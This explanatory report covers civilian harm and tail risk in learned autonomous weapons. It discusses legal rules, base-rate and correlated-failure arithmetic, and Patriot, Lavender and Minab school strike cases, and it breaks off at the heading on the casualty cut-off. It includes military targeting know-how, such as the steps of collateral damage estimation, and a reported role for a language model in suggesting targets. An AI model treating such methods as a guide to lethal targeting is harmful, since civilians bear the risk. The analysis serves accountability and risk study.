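# Bounding Civilian Harm and Estimating Tail Risk in Learned Autonomous Weapons

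## What learned autonomous weapons are and which harms must be bounded

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person activates it. A learned autonomous weapon does this using a model trained on a large number of examples, rather than rules its developers wrote for tasks such as telling a tank from a tractor. Such a weapon can hit what it aims at almost every time and still, on rare occasions, kill many civilians at once. Whoever decides whether armed forces may use it has to ask how often that will happen and how severe the harm could be.

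### What counts as autonomous

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by their function. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate to promote the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", a generalised description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle (*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). The person who activates it therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The United States uses much the same definition in its Directive 3000.09, and the passage quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) explicitly includes weapons that a human supervisor can override.

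States have converged on a similar working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. It appears in a report that a United Nations expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the group's chair told the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, the chair explained how he read the text in a session recorded in a United Nations transcript. He said the characterisation depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon if people give it a class of targets and it determines which members of the class to attack. He contrasted this with an attack on a particular enemy formation that the attackers have singled out themselves. The Review Conference, held in November, left open whether binding rules will follow, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

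None of these definitions mentions machine learning, and a landmine satisfies most of them. Lundgren and Wood think this breadth makes the standard definition useless for many purposes, and their criticism is reasonable when the purpose is estimating risk. An engineer can list the conditions under which a pressure mine explodes, but nobody can do the same for a large trained model, so evidence about its behaviour has to come mainly from testing. Lundgren and Wood also argue that a weapon that kept learning in the field could almost certainly not pass the testing required for lawful fielding, because the version in use would no longer be the version tested.

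Remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems are easily confused with learned autonomous weapons, but with both, a person orders the attack. The operator of a remotely piloted drone watches the video, chooses the target and orders the shot, even if software helps keep the aircraft stable. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people to act on. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons by their physical effect, since at least one layer of human decision comes between the software's output and any use of force. Its examples include Project Maven, an American programme that detects and labels objects in video and satellite images for analysts, and Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly cross-references intelligence to suggest targets. Sari notes that some automated tools leave the operator little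 to do but confirm, though even then the operator might catch an error.

### What is in use, and how little outsiders know

Weapons with autonomous functions have been in use since at least 1980, when the Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles, entered service. According to Sari, more than twenty other states have adopted it. Sari also lists the Dutch Goalkeeper, the German MANTIS gun system, and the Israeli Harpy and Harop, which are loitering munitions that circle over an area until they find something to attack. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where civilians are absent, and almost always with an operator who can intervene in real time. The ICRC also sees these limits loosening as armed forces attack more kinds of target, use more offensive loitering munitions and rely more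 on artificial intelligence in targeting.

It is much harder to say how many weapons in use in 2026 combine a trained model with the ability to attack without human intervention. Counting autonomous weapons would not answer this, because some, such as radar-guided guns, can run on rules that engineers wrote by hand. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, and senior American defence officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed any. The ICRC, by contrast, calls autonomous weapons a fact of contemporary conflicts. Much of that disagreement is about definitions, because the ICRC counts mines and supervised defensive guns. The rest is due to missing evidence. Anews observes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.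 Wreckage or a video clip can show that a drone hit a truck, but seldom shows who or what chose the truck as the target.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of force by the system against one selected target. A commander might send a loitering munition to attack armoured vehicles in a stretch of countryside over two hours.

Armed forces normally choose targets by narrowing a pool of candidates. In the NATO procedure that Sari describes, staff filter the candidates in successive stages, including a legal review, and the attacking unit must positively identify the target just before the attack. With an autonomous weapon, people still choose the category of target, the area and the hours before launch. They might specify armoured vehicles in a particular area this afternoon, and the weapon then selects which vehicle to attack and when.

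The weapon first measures the scene with cameras, infrared detectors or radar. Smoke, darkness or a decoy can make these measurements unreliable, and the sensors cannot detect some facts, such as who is inside a closed vehicle.

The next step, classification, nearly always contains the learned component. The model takes the measurements and gives a score to each category it knows, such as 0.93 for armoured vehicle and 0.04 for lorry. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a short white paper hostile to these weapons, argues that regulators should concentrate on this classifier. Its most useful point is about drift, which occurs because a model learns from data gathered at one time and place but is used in war at another, when soldiers may have changed uniforms, for instance. Any difference between the conditions of training or testing and those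 of use is called distribution shift.

During selection, the system compares the scores with a threshold, applies any limits people have set on area and time, and chooses one object. Engineers may write this step by hand or train it as well. During the attack, the munition tracks the object, sometimes using a second learned model, and flies into it. The final stage is the effect, when blast and fragments reach anyone nearby and the software can no longer stop them.

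A learned autonomous weapon can harm civilians in three ways. It may attack the wrong target, such as a farm vehicle that the classifier scored as armour. It may attack the right target while civilians are standing beside it. Or it may malfunction, so that the munition loses its track and lands on a house. The hit rate, which is the share of engagements in which the weapon strikes what it aimed at, counts only malfunctions as failures, so a strike on the farm vehicle would count as a success.

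An autonomous weapon can hit the wrong target even when its classifier makes no mistake. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then goes back to carrying only civilians before the strike. A weapon programmed to strike that bus would identify it correctly and kill the passengers. The ICRC therefore wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, whose status is unlikely to change between activation and impact. It wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, since a soldier can surrender or be wounded in seconds.

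### Four rules of law

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. The most relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

*Distinction* (Article 48) requires parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities (Article 51(3)).

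If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must presume that they are (Article 50(1)). If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is serving a military purpose, the attacker must presume that it is not (Article 52(3)). The treaty does not define "doubt" numerically, but with a classifier, somebody has to set the threshold above which a score counts as an identification.

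The rule of *proportionality* (Article 51(5)(b)) prohibits an attack on a military objective if the attack may be expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

Article 57 requires *precautions in attack*. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimize incidental harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

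Not every state has joined the protocol. Turkey reminded the expert group that it is not a party, and that consenting to the group's text did not mean accepting the point as customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Still, the core of these rules is widely accepted as customary law, and Sari treats the duty to verify targets as part of it.

Lawyers disagree about when that verification must happen. The ICRC regards each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, so the commander must assess in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and time it is active. Sari replies that the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and that because nobody can fully verify an object that has not been found yet, the duty continues after launch and the machine does part of the verification. His reading seems closer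 to how the weapon works, but it means the commander cannot complete the proportionality judgement at launch either, because that judgement presupposes a verified target. Under either position, the commander needs to know beforehand how often the weapon's identifications will be wrong.

### Incidental harm and misidentification

When a strike on a tank kills a family in the house next door, the law calls the deaths incidental, and everyday military language calls them collateral damage. They can be lawful, if the attacker took feasible precautions and the expected toll was not excessive. Misidentification, which means treating a civilian person or object as a military target, is a different failure. The proportionality rule weighs civilian loss against the military advantage of hitting a lawful target. If the target was a bus full of commuters, there was no advantage to put on the other side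 of the scale. (The attackers may still have acted lawfully, if they did everything feasible to verify the target and made a reasonable mistake. The passengers are dead either way.)

Collateral damage estimation, the military procedure for predicting civilian harm from a planned strike, assumes that planners have identified the target correctly and counts the people likely to be around it. The count leaves out the commuters because they were mistaken for the target, so even a strict limit on every estimate would not limit deaths from misidentification. Harm from a malfunctioning munition does not fit neatly under either collateral damage or misidentification, since the attackers aimed at a lawful target and the victims may be nowhere near it. A useful bound on civilian harm has to cover collateral damage, misidentification and malfunction.

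### A small example of the probabilities

Some would object to using probabilities to bound such harm at all. Writing about complex swarms, the ICRC doubts that a commander with only probability distributions can reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects, and it concludes that such learned systems would probably be indiscriminate by nature. The objection is serious, but probability alone cannot justify it, because commanders also know only statistically where artillery shells will land. Gunners have measured that scatter well, and the harder problem is whether anyone can measure a learned weapon's failures comparably well.

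Suppose that, of every 1,000 engagements by a hypothetical weapon, the true long-run average is 989 that harm no civilian, 10 that each kill one bystander beside a lawful target, and one in which the weapon mistakes a bus for a military vehicle and kills 40 people. If a catastrophe is an engagement that kills at least ten civilians, its *probability per engagement* is 1 in 1,000, which sounds small.

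Armed forces use a weapon many times, though. Over 500 engagements, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent, so the *probability over many engagements* of at least one catastrophe is about 39 percent. A tolerance, the highest probability of a stated harm that the responsible authority accepts, therefore means little without a stated amount of use. Keeping the chance of any catastrophe in 500 engagements down to 1 percent would require a rate of about 1 in 50,000 per engagement. These calculations assume that engagements fail independently, but copies of the same model share the same blind spots, so real catastrophes may come in clusters.

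The *average harm* is 50 deaths per 1,000 engagements, or 0.05 per engagement. A weapon that killed one bystander in every twentieth engagement and none in the others would have the same average. Here the misidentification alone caused 40 of the 50 deaths, so a limit only on incidental harm would have covered just the other 10. The *worst-case harm* in this pattern is 40 deaths, but only because the example stipulates it. In a real record, a later event could be worse than any so far, for example if the weapon hit a fuller bus.

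Testers see only a sample of the true pattern, and *confidence* describes how much that sample allows them to rule out. Suppose they run 100 realistic trials of this weapon, whose true catastrophe rate is 1 in 1,000 engagements. About 90 percent of the time, they would see no catastrophe. But a weapon with a rate of 3 in 100 would also complete 100 trials without a catastrophe about one time in twenty. At 95 percent confidence, a clean result therefore excludes only rates above roughly 3 in 100. This upper confidence bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with the results, is thirty times the true rate. It holds only for the operating conditions that the trials represented: the places, times, targets, weather and enemy behaviour. If no trial included a bus, the results provide almost no evidence about how the weapon would behave near one.

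## Why a high hit rate can hide rare catastrophic failures

People who make or use weapons often quote hit rates, partly because it is easy to count how often a munition reached what it was aimed at. But civilian harm also depends on what the target was, who stood near it, how many other objects the system considered before choosing it, and whether every other copy of the weapon would have made the same choice. The hit rate measures none of these, so a weapon that hits 95 percent of the time may be safer than the artillery it replaces or much more dangerous.

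### Aim and identity

Suppose an army launches 100 loitering munitions against tanks. Ten malfunction and fall in fields. The other 90 hit what they aimed at, so the hit rate is 90 percent, but the classifier misclassified some tractors as tanks, and the munitions destroy 80 tanks and 10 tractors. The manufacturer then improves the guidance but not the classifier. Of the next 100 munitions, 99 hit what they aimed at. If the ratio of tanks to tractors stays the same, they destroy 88 tanks and 11 tractors. The hit rate has risen to 99 percent even though the munitions destroy one more tractor than before.

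The best-known figures for AI-guided drones in Ukraine leave the same gap. Kateryna Bondar, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of successfully engaging its target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. An improvement of that kind is plausible, largely because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone in the last stretch of the flight, and software that tracks the target lets the drone finish without the link. But a person has usually picked the target already, so the figure measures how often the drone reaches that target and doesn't show how well a machine would choose one.

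It also omits what kinds of object the drones struck, who was nearby, and where the other 20 to 30 percent came down, all of which a civilian-harm assessment would need. No one can put a margin of error on the 70–80 percent range without knowing the number of flights and the rule for confirming a hit. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a much lower estimate from a Ukrainian drone developer, who said that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets. The two figures could both be correct, because a drone can be good at reaching a vehicle but poor at finding one. Neither figure measures how often a system mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

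### When civilians far outnumber targets

Even a low misidentification rate can produce many wrongful attacks if the weapon scans enough civilians. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. The system detects 95 percent of the military vehicles, misidentifies 1 percent of the civilian vehicles as military, and attacks everything it identifies as military.

| | Attacked | Left alone | Total |
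|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The system judged 9,896 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 98.96 percent. Yet 99 of the 194 vehicles it attacked were civilian, slightly more than half. Accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that never attacked anything would score higher, at 99 percent, by being right about all 9,900 civilian vehicles.

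Statisticians call the share of military vehicles in the traffic the *base rate*. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks that fall on military vehicles is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For the same software, the share of attacks that are correct is 49 percent when *p* is 1 percent and 99 percent when *p* is 50 percent. Testers often use roughly equal numbers of each kind of object because that is an efficient way to measure *d* and *f*. The share of correct attacks in such a test therefore applies to a battlefield where about half the vehicles are tanks.

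Commanders can reduce the risk to civilians by restricting the weapon to a place and an hour with few of them, which raises *p* in the formula. In an area where half the vehicles are military, only about one attack in 96 would fall on a civilian vehicle. The benefit lasts only while the traffic stays that way. If a column of fleeing families turns onto the road an hour after launch, *p* falls sharply, but the weapon keeps applying the same threshold. Engineers could also improve the classifier, but the improvement would have to be large. For 19 of every 20 attacks to fall on military vehicles in the original example, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000 without losing any detections.

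The chance of at least one misidentification rises with the number of times a system checks each vehicle, as well as with the number of vehicles. A system that checks the same bus ten times, with an independent 1 percent chance of error each time, has nearly a 10 percent chance of misidentifying it at least once.

The record of American Patriot batteries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how a high hit rate can hide catastrophic failures. These batteries combine a radar with missiles to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed their performance in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the board judged eight of those engagements to be certain successes and the ninth a probable one. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US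 Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the three men aboard. The missiles very probably hit the intended object in all eleven engagements, but identification was dreadful, since two of the eleven objects, or 18 percent, were friendly aircraft.

The board attributed the friendly-fire shootdowns largely to how often Patriots encountered friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units, so Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the true number was two million, the system made one fatal error per million observations. Friendly aircraft still made up nearly a fifth of what it shot down, because there were so many of them and so few enemy missiles.

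The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado (2004) describes how one such error happened. The Patriot classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its criteria for that class were very broad. The jet's identification signal had probably failed, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Engineers had written the criteria by hand, without machine learning. A learned classifier faces the same base rates, and nobody can read its criteria.

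### Errors concentrated in small subgroups

In the vehicle example, every civilian vehicle had the same 1 percent chance of a false alarm, but real classifiers make far more mistakes on some kinds of vehicle than on others. Suppose testers show a classifier 10,000 images of civilian vehicles, of which 50 are buses at dusk. It misidentifies half of those buses and 0.5 percent of everything else. That is about 75 errors, or a false-alarm rate of 0.75 percent, so the weapon passes a test that requires a rate below 1 percent. If it is then used at dusk on a road where most of the traffic is buses, it will misidentify about half of them.

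Medicine has some of the clearest measurements of this effect, since hospitals can go back and check. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, examined a model that detected collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain (the tube doctors insert to treat the condition), and 0.77 for patients without one. The model had apparently learned in part to recognise the treatment. The overall score hid its weaker performance on untreated patients, for whom an alert would be most useful.

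Project Maven, the American military's image-analysis programme, identifies objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, according to Livingstone. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. An army that tested such a system only in summer could report its accuracy truthfully and still not know how much worse it performs in winter.

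Good testers report results separately for subgroups such as snow, dusk or buses, but they cannot break down results by a category that nobody thought to record. There are also too many combinations of vehicle, weather, viewing angle and load to collect enough images of each. An opponent also has a strong incentive to search for subgroups where the classifier performs badly. Once soldiers learn that a certain tarpaulin makes a lorry look civilian to the classifier, or that a certain decoy draws fire towards a village, failures that were rare in testing become common in use.

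### Failures of very different severity

So far we have counted every error equally. But a munition that misses its target may land in an empty field or on a market, and either counts as one miss in the hit rate.

Two systems that each miss 50 times in 1,000 engagements have the same 95 percent hit rate, even if one causes far more civilian deaths. If the first system kills one civilian for every ten misses on average, it causes an average of 5 deaths per 1,000 engagements. If the second kills at the same rate on 49 of its misses but kills 100 civilians on the other, it causes 104.9 deaths on average, about 21 times as many.

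A test may not distinguish the two systems either. If the miss that kills 100 people happens at a long-run rate of one in 1,000 engagements, a test of 200 engagements has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) of including one. The other 82 percent of the time, testers would see both systems miss about ten times with perhaps one simulated death, and they would reasonably call the systems equivalent. If the test does include one, it would show an average of at least 0.5 deaths per engagement, nearly five times the second system's true average of about 0.105. A test of this size would therefore usually put the second system's average far too low, and otherwise far too high.

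Improving the hit rate may not reduce expected deaths much. Eliminating 20 of the second system's ordinary misses would raise its hit rate from 95 to 97 percent but reduce expected deaths only from 104.9 to 102.9. Developers tend to work on ordinary misses first because those are the ones that show up in tests.

Misidentification and a high death toll can also have the same cause. A bus is large, warm and metallic, which may be why a classifier confuses it with a military vehicle, and it carries forty people. If the system is most likely to misidentify crowded vehicles, multiplying the average error rate by the average number of people per vehicle will underestimate deaths.

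### One fault, many weapons

Every copy of a learned weapon normally runs the same model. Suppose a force uses 100 munitions a day, and each has a 1 percent chance of misidentifying its target. If the errors are independent, the probability of ten or more in a day is below one in ten million. But if they all come from one flaw that a certain condition triggers, such as a type of haze that covers the region one day in a hundred, then all 100 munitions strike the wrong target on that day and the other 99 days pass without an error. Both cases average one misidentification a day.

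The Patriot had a fault of this kind in an earlier war. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to a tiny rounding error in the way the software kept time. The error grew for as long as the system ran. After about 100 hours it had reached a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the Scud in the wrong part of the sky. Other batteries with the same software had the same defect, and a test of a few hours would have found almost nothing wrong.

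Copies of one model produce the same score when given the same image, so if one misjudges it, they all do. Human crews can also share mistakes, when they have had the same poor training or believe the same false report, but gunners differ in eyesight, experience and caution, and some will hesitate. Because the copies behave identically, a thousand successful engagements in similar conditions are weaker evidence than a thousand independent successes, and may amount to one success repeated a thousand times. Uniformity also has an advantage, since engineers who find a flaw can correct every copy at once, provided that somebody notices the pattern and has the authority to stop the weapons in the meantime.

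### When the test is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the testers know which objects were really military, but the test image labels used to score a classifier contain mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and sound datasets. If labels are wrong that often, a test cannot confirm that a system fails only once in 1,000 times.

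Systematic labelling errors can make a bad system look good. This makes them more dangerous than random errors, which tend to lower a good system's score. If the same analysts labelled the training and test data, and they mistook a certain kind of building for a barracks, a model that learned their mistake will be marked correct when it repeats it.

The reporting on Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, suggests both problems. Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred and found that 90 percent belonged to militant groups. After that, the officers said, the army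 treated the system's output almost as an order. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The reported 10 percent error rate is the share of *marked people* whom the system marked wrongly. It corresponds to the 51 percent in the vehicle example, not the 1 percent, so it already accounts for the base rate. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake, though nobody has established how many of them the army attacked. Both figures depend on what the checkers counted as correct. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A check that used the same loose definition would have counted some wrongly marked people as correct.

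The 90 percent figure also covered only the person marked. Abraham's sources said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it attacked, often at home. A perfectly accurate list would not have prevented those deaths. The Israeli military disputes this account. It denies using an artificial intelligence system to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The error rate deserves less confidence than the Patriot figures because it rests on anonymous testimony about an internal check that no outsider has examined.

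Tests can also mislead when every label is right but the conditions are easier than those in combat. Israel's M85 submunition, a small bomb that artillery shells scatter by the dozen, had no software. One version carried a self-destruct mechanism to prevent it from lying unexploded for civilians to find, and tests had put its failure rate at around 1 percent. King, Dullum and Østern inspected strike sites in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war and reported a failure rate of about 10 percent in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007). For every 10,000 submunitions, that means about 1,000 unexploded bombs in fields and gardens, where the tests predicted 100. They argued that the tests had not reproduced combat conditions, in which the bombs land on soft soil, slopes and vegetation, which makes this a case of distribution shift in a mechanical fuse. Tests of a device that has to recognise things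 call for at least as much suspicion, since these tests were wrong by a factor of ten about a device that only had to explode when it landed.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. As far as anyone has shown, no learned autonomous weapon took part. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, and people approved the target. Bloomberg has published the most detailed account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, drawing on officials familiar with it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, The New Indian Express' summary of that account, says that intelligence staff, imagery specialists, legal advisers and commanders all reviewed the site before the attack.

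The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's parallel military force. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), found that the building was part of the base until the authorities fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. Amnesty International (2026) identified the wall around the school and people in front of it in a satellite image from December 2025. On the morning of the attack, staff learned that bombs were falling on Tehran and began calling parents to collect their children. According to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian casualties, a teacher who survived told reporters that the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. Some staff had moved children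 into the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area too.

Iranian state media put the death toll at about 150 the next day and at 168 soon afterwards. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put it at 175 or more. In April the county prosecutor lowered the official toll to 156, including a six-month-old foetus. Airwars checked the names one by one and recorded at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, with an upper estimate of 168. The Airwars range is the best supported because it rests on identified individuals, and few strikes are documented this fully. The strike exceeds a threshold of ten deaths on any of these counts, since even the lowest is about fifteen times that number.

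American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, according to Bloomberg's sources, and planners had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in days. Accounts differ on how much software contributed to the selection. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day from within Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for the software. Albergotti's sources said that Claude scanned and summarised documents, that Maven could suggest and rank targets, and that the Minab compound had probably come from a list people had built over decades.

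Accounts agree much more about the bad data. In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software had alerts for rechecking old intelligence and that officials passed over them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had also cut its civilian-harm team, another possible check, from ten people to one, Bloomberg's sources said, and no member of the team looked at the Minab site.

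Whether Maven shares the blame is in dispute. Pentagon investigators concluded that over-reliance on artificial intelligence, flawed intelligence and outdated imagery all contributed, according to the Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some military personnel had expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated information. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources likewise blamed people, and said a machine comparing old and new satellite images might well have caught the change.

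These positions conflict less than they seem to. People failed to keep the record current and also assumed that the software would catch outdated records, which Palantir says it was never meant to do. The second mistake matters even if Maven had no bug. Bloomberg reports that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that such a check was feasible but is not an admission of fault. All of this relies on unnamed officials and may need revising, since the Pentagon had still not released its own report in mid-October 2026.

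On 17 September, a United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike, and that the strike amounted to the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission found that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). It asked American officials for information and meetings and received no reply. It rejected the explanation that the missiles had been meant for a neighbouring building and gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission as saying that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence", and reports its conclusion that the United States had acted recklessly.

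The UN mission found that American forces relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and did not adequately verify it, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Pentagon officials have instead pointed to an old entry in a database. The two accounts could both be true if planners believed that a commander was inside what they took for a military building, but the published evidence does not settle this. The American government has acknowledged little. The head of Central Command told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us."

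### What carries over to learned autonomous weapons

On the mission's account, the missiles that hit the school struck the building they were aimed at. A log of hits would record them as successes. Even if somebody went back and marked Minab as the day's only failure among 1,000 strikes, the success rate would still be 99.9 percent. (It would be a mistake to turn this around and estimate a catastrophe rate of one in 1,000. The world knows about Minab because so many children died there, and nobody has examined the other strikes with the same care. The UN mission also attributed to American forces a deadly strike the same day on a sports hall in Lamerd, which Central Command denies carrying out.)

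Suppose five reviewers each have an 80 percent chance of catching a wrongly listed building. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all consult the same outdated record, they will tend to miss it together, and the five checks provide little more protection than one. Engineers can unknowingly build the same flaw into a learned autonomous weapon. Its map of protected sites, its list of permitted targets and a separate program to block unlawful attacks may all draw on a database that still shows a school as a barracks.

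Other features of the Minab case do not apply to learned weapons. It provides no evidence of how often a trained classifier would mistake a school for a military building, because by the available accounts no classifier made that identification. The target was a fixed building that people had listed in advance and had days to examine, even if they were rushed, whereas a weapon choosing among moving vehicles may have only seconds. But automation might also have helped, since a munition with a camera and a good model might have recognised the playground on its approach, if its designers had given it that task and the authority to abort.

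There is little evidence so far that autonomous weapons are safer overall. They might still prove to be, as Albergotti suggests by comparing them to self-driving cars, even though their rare accidents cause more outrage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of the early American use of artificial intelligence in targeting in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. A before-and-after comparison cannot show that the software caused the rise, since the pace and purpose of a campaign change as well. Outsiders can check the claim about self-driving cars against records of distance driven and accidents, but no armed force has published equivalent records for its targeting software.

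## Choosing a measure of civilian harm and setting a limit

Armed forces already estimate civilian harm before they attack. The best-documented procedure is American, because the Pentagon has released one edition of the rules its analysts follow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015). That edition has since been replaced, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) shows that analysts still learn the same five levels of analysis, which they use to forecast the harm from one strike on one known target. A learned autonomous weapon also needs a limit on harm that nobody forecast, over thousands of engagements. The history of the older limits shows how such limits tend to fail.

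### How analysts estimate collateral damage

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list of protected places. The 2015 edition makes the Defense Intelligence Agency responsible for a database of schools, embassies, and religious and cultural sites, among others. When planners propose a target, an analyst first confirms that somebody has positively identified it, and stops the analysis if nobody has.

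The analyst then draws a boundary around the target at a distance called the *collateral effects radius*, which combines the reach of the weapon's blast and fragments with its likely error. If no civilians or civilian objects lie inside the boundary, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level. Level 1 uses one radius large enough for nearly any conventional weapon the United States owns. Level 2 assumes a guided weapon, level 3 a particular weapon, and level 4 a particular weapon used in a way that confines its effects. The boundary tends to shrink at each level, but the commander has less freedom in how to attack.

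A "low" estimate still leaves some risk. At the first three levels, the radius ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 percent chance of serious wounds. American planners already use a numerical tolerance, then, but it applies to one bystander at a known distance from one explosion.

At level 5, civilians remain inside the boundary despite the earlier restrictions, or the target itself has a partly civilian use. The analyst now estimates the casualties in each affected building:

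casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor).

The population figure comes from a regional table with separate values for day and night. The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how close the building is and whether people are indoors. For example, a block of flats might have 9,000 square feet of floor space, half of it inside the boundary, and a casualty factor of 0.25. If the table gives six people per 1,000 square feet at night and two by day, the night estimate is 4.5 × 6 × 0.25 = 6.75, which the analyst rounds up to 7. The day estimate is 2.25, which rounds up to 3.

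In the 2015 edition, this number determined who could approve the strike. The rules of engagement set a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*. An estimate above it counted as "high", which did not rule out the strike but meant that someone more senior had to decide. With a cut-off of five, a commander could approve the attack on this target by day. A strike that could only take place at night would need approval from the defense secretary or the president, unless they had delegated the decision.

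### The rise and removal of the cut-off

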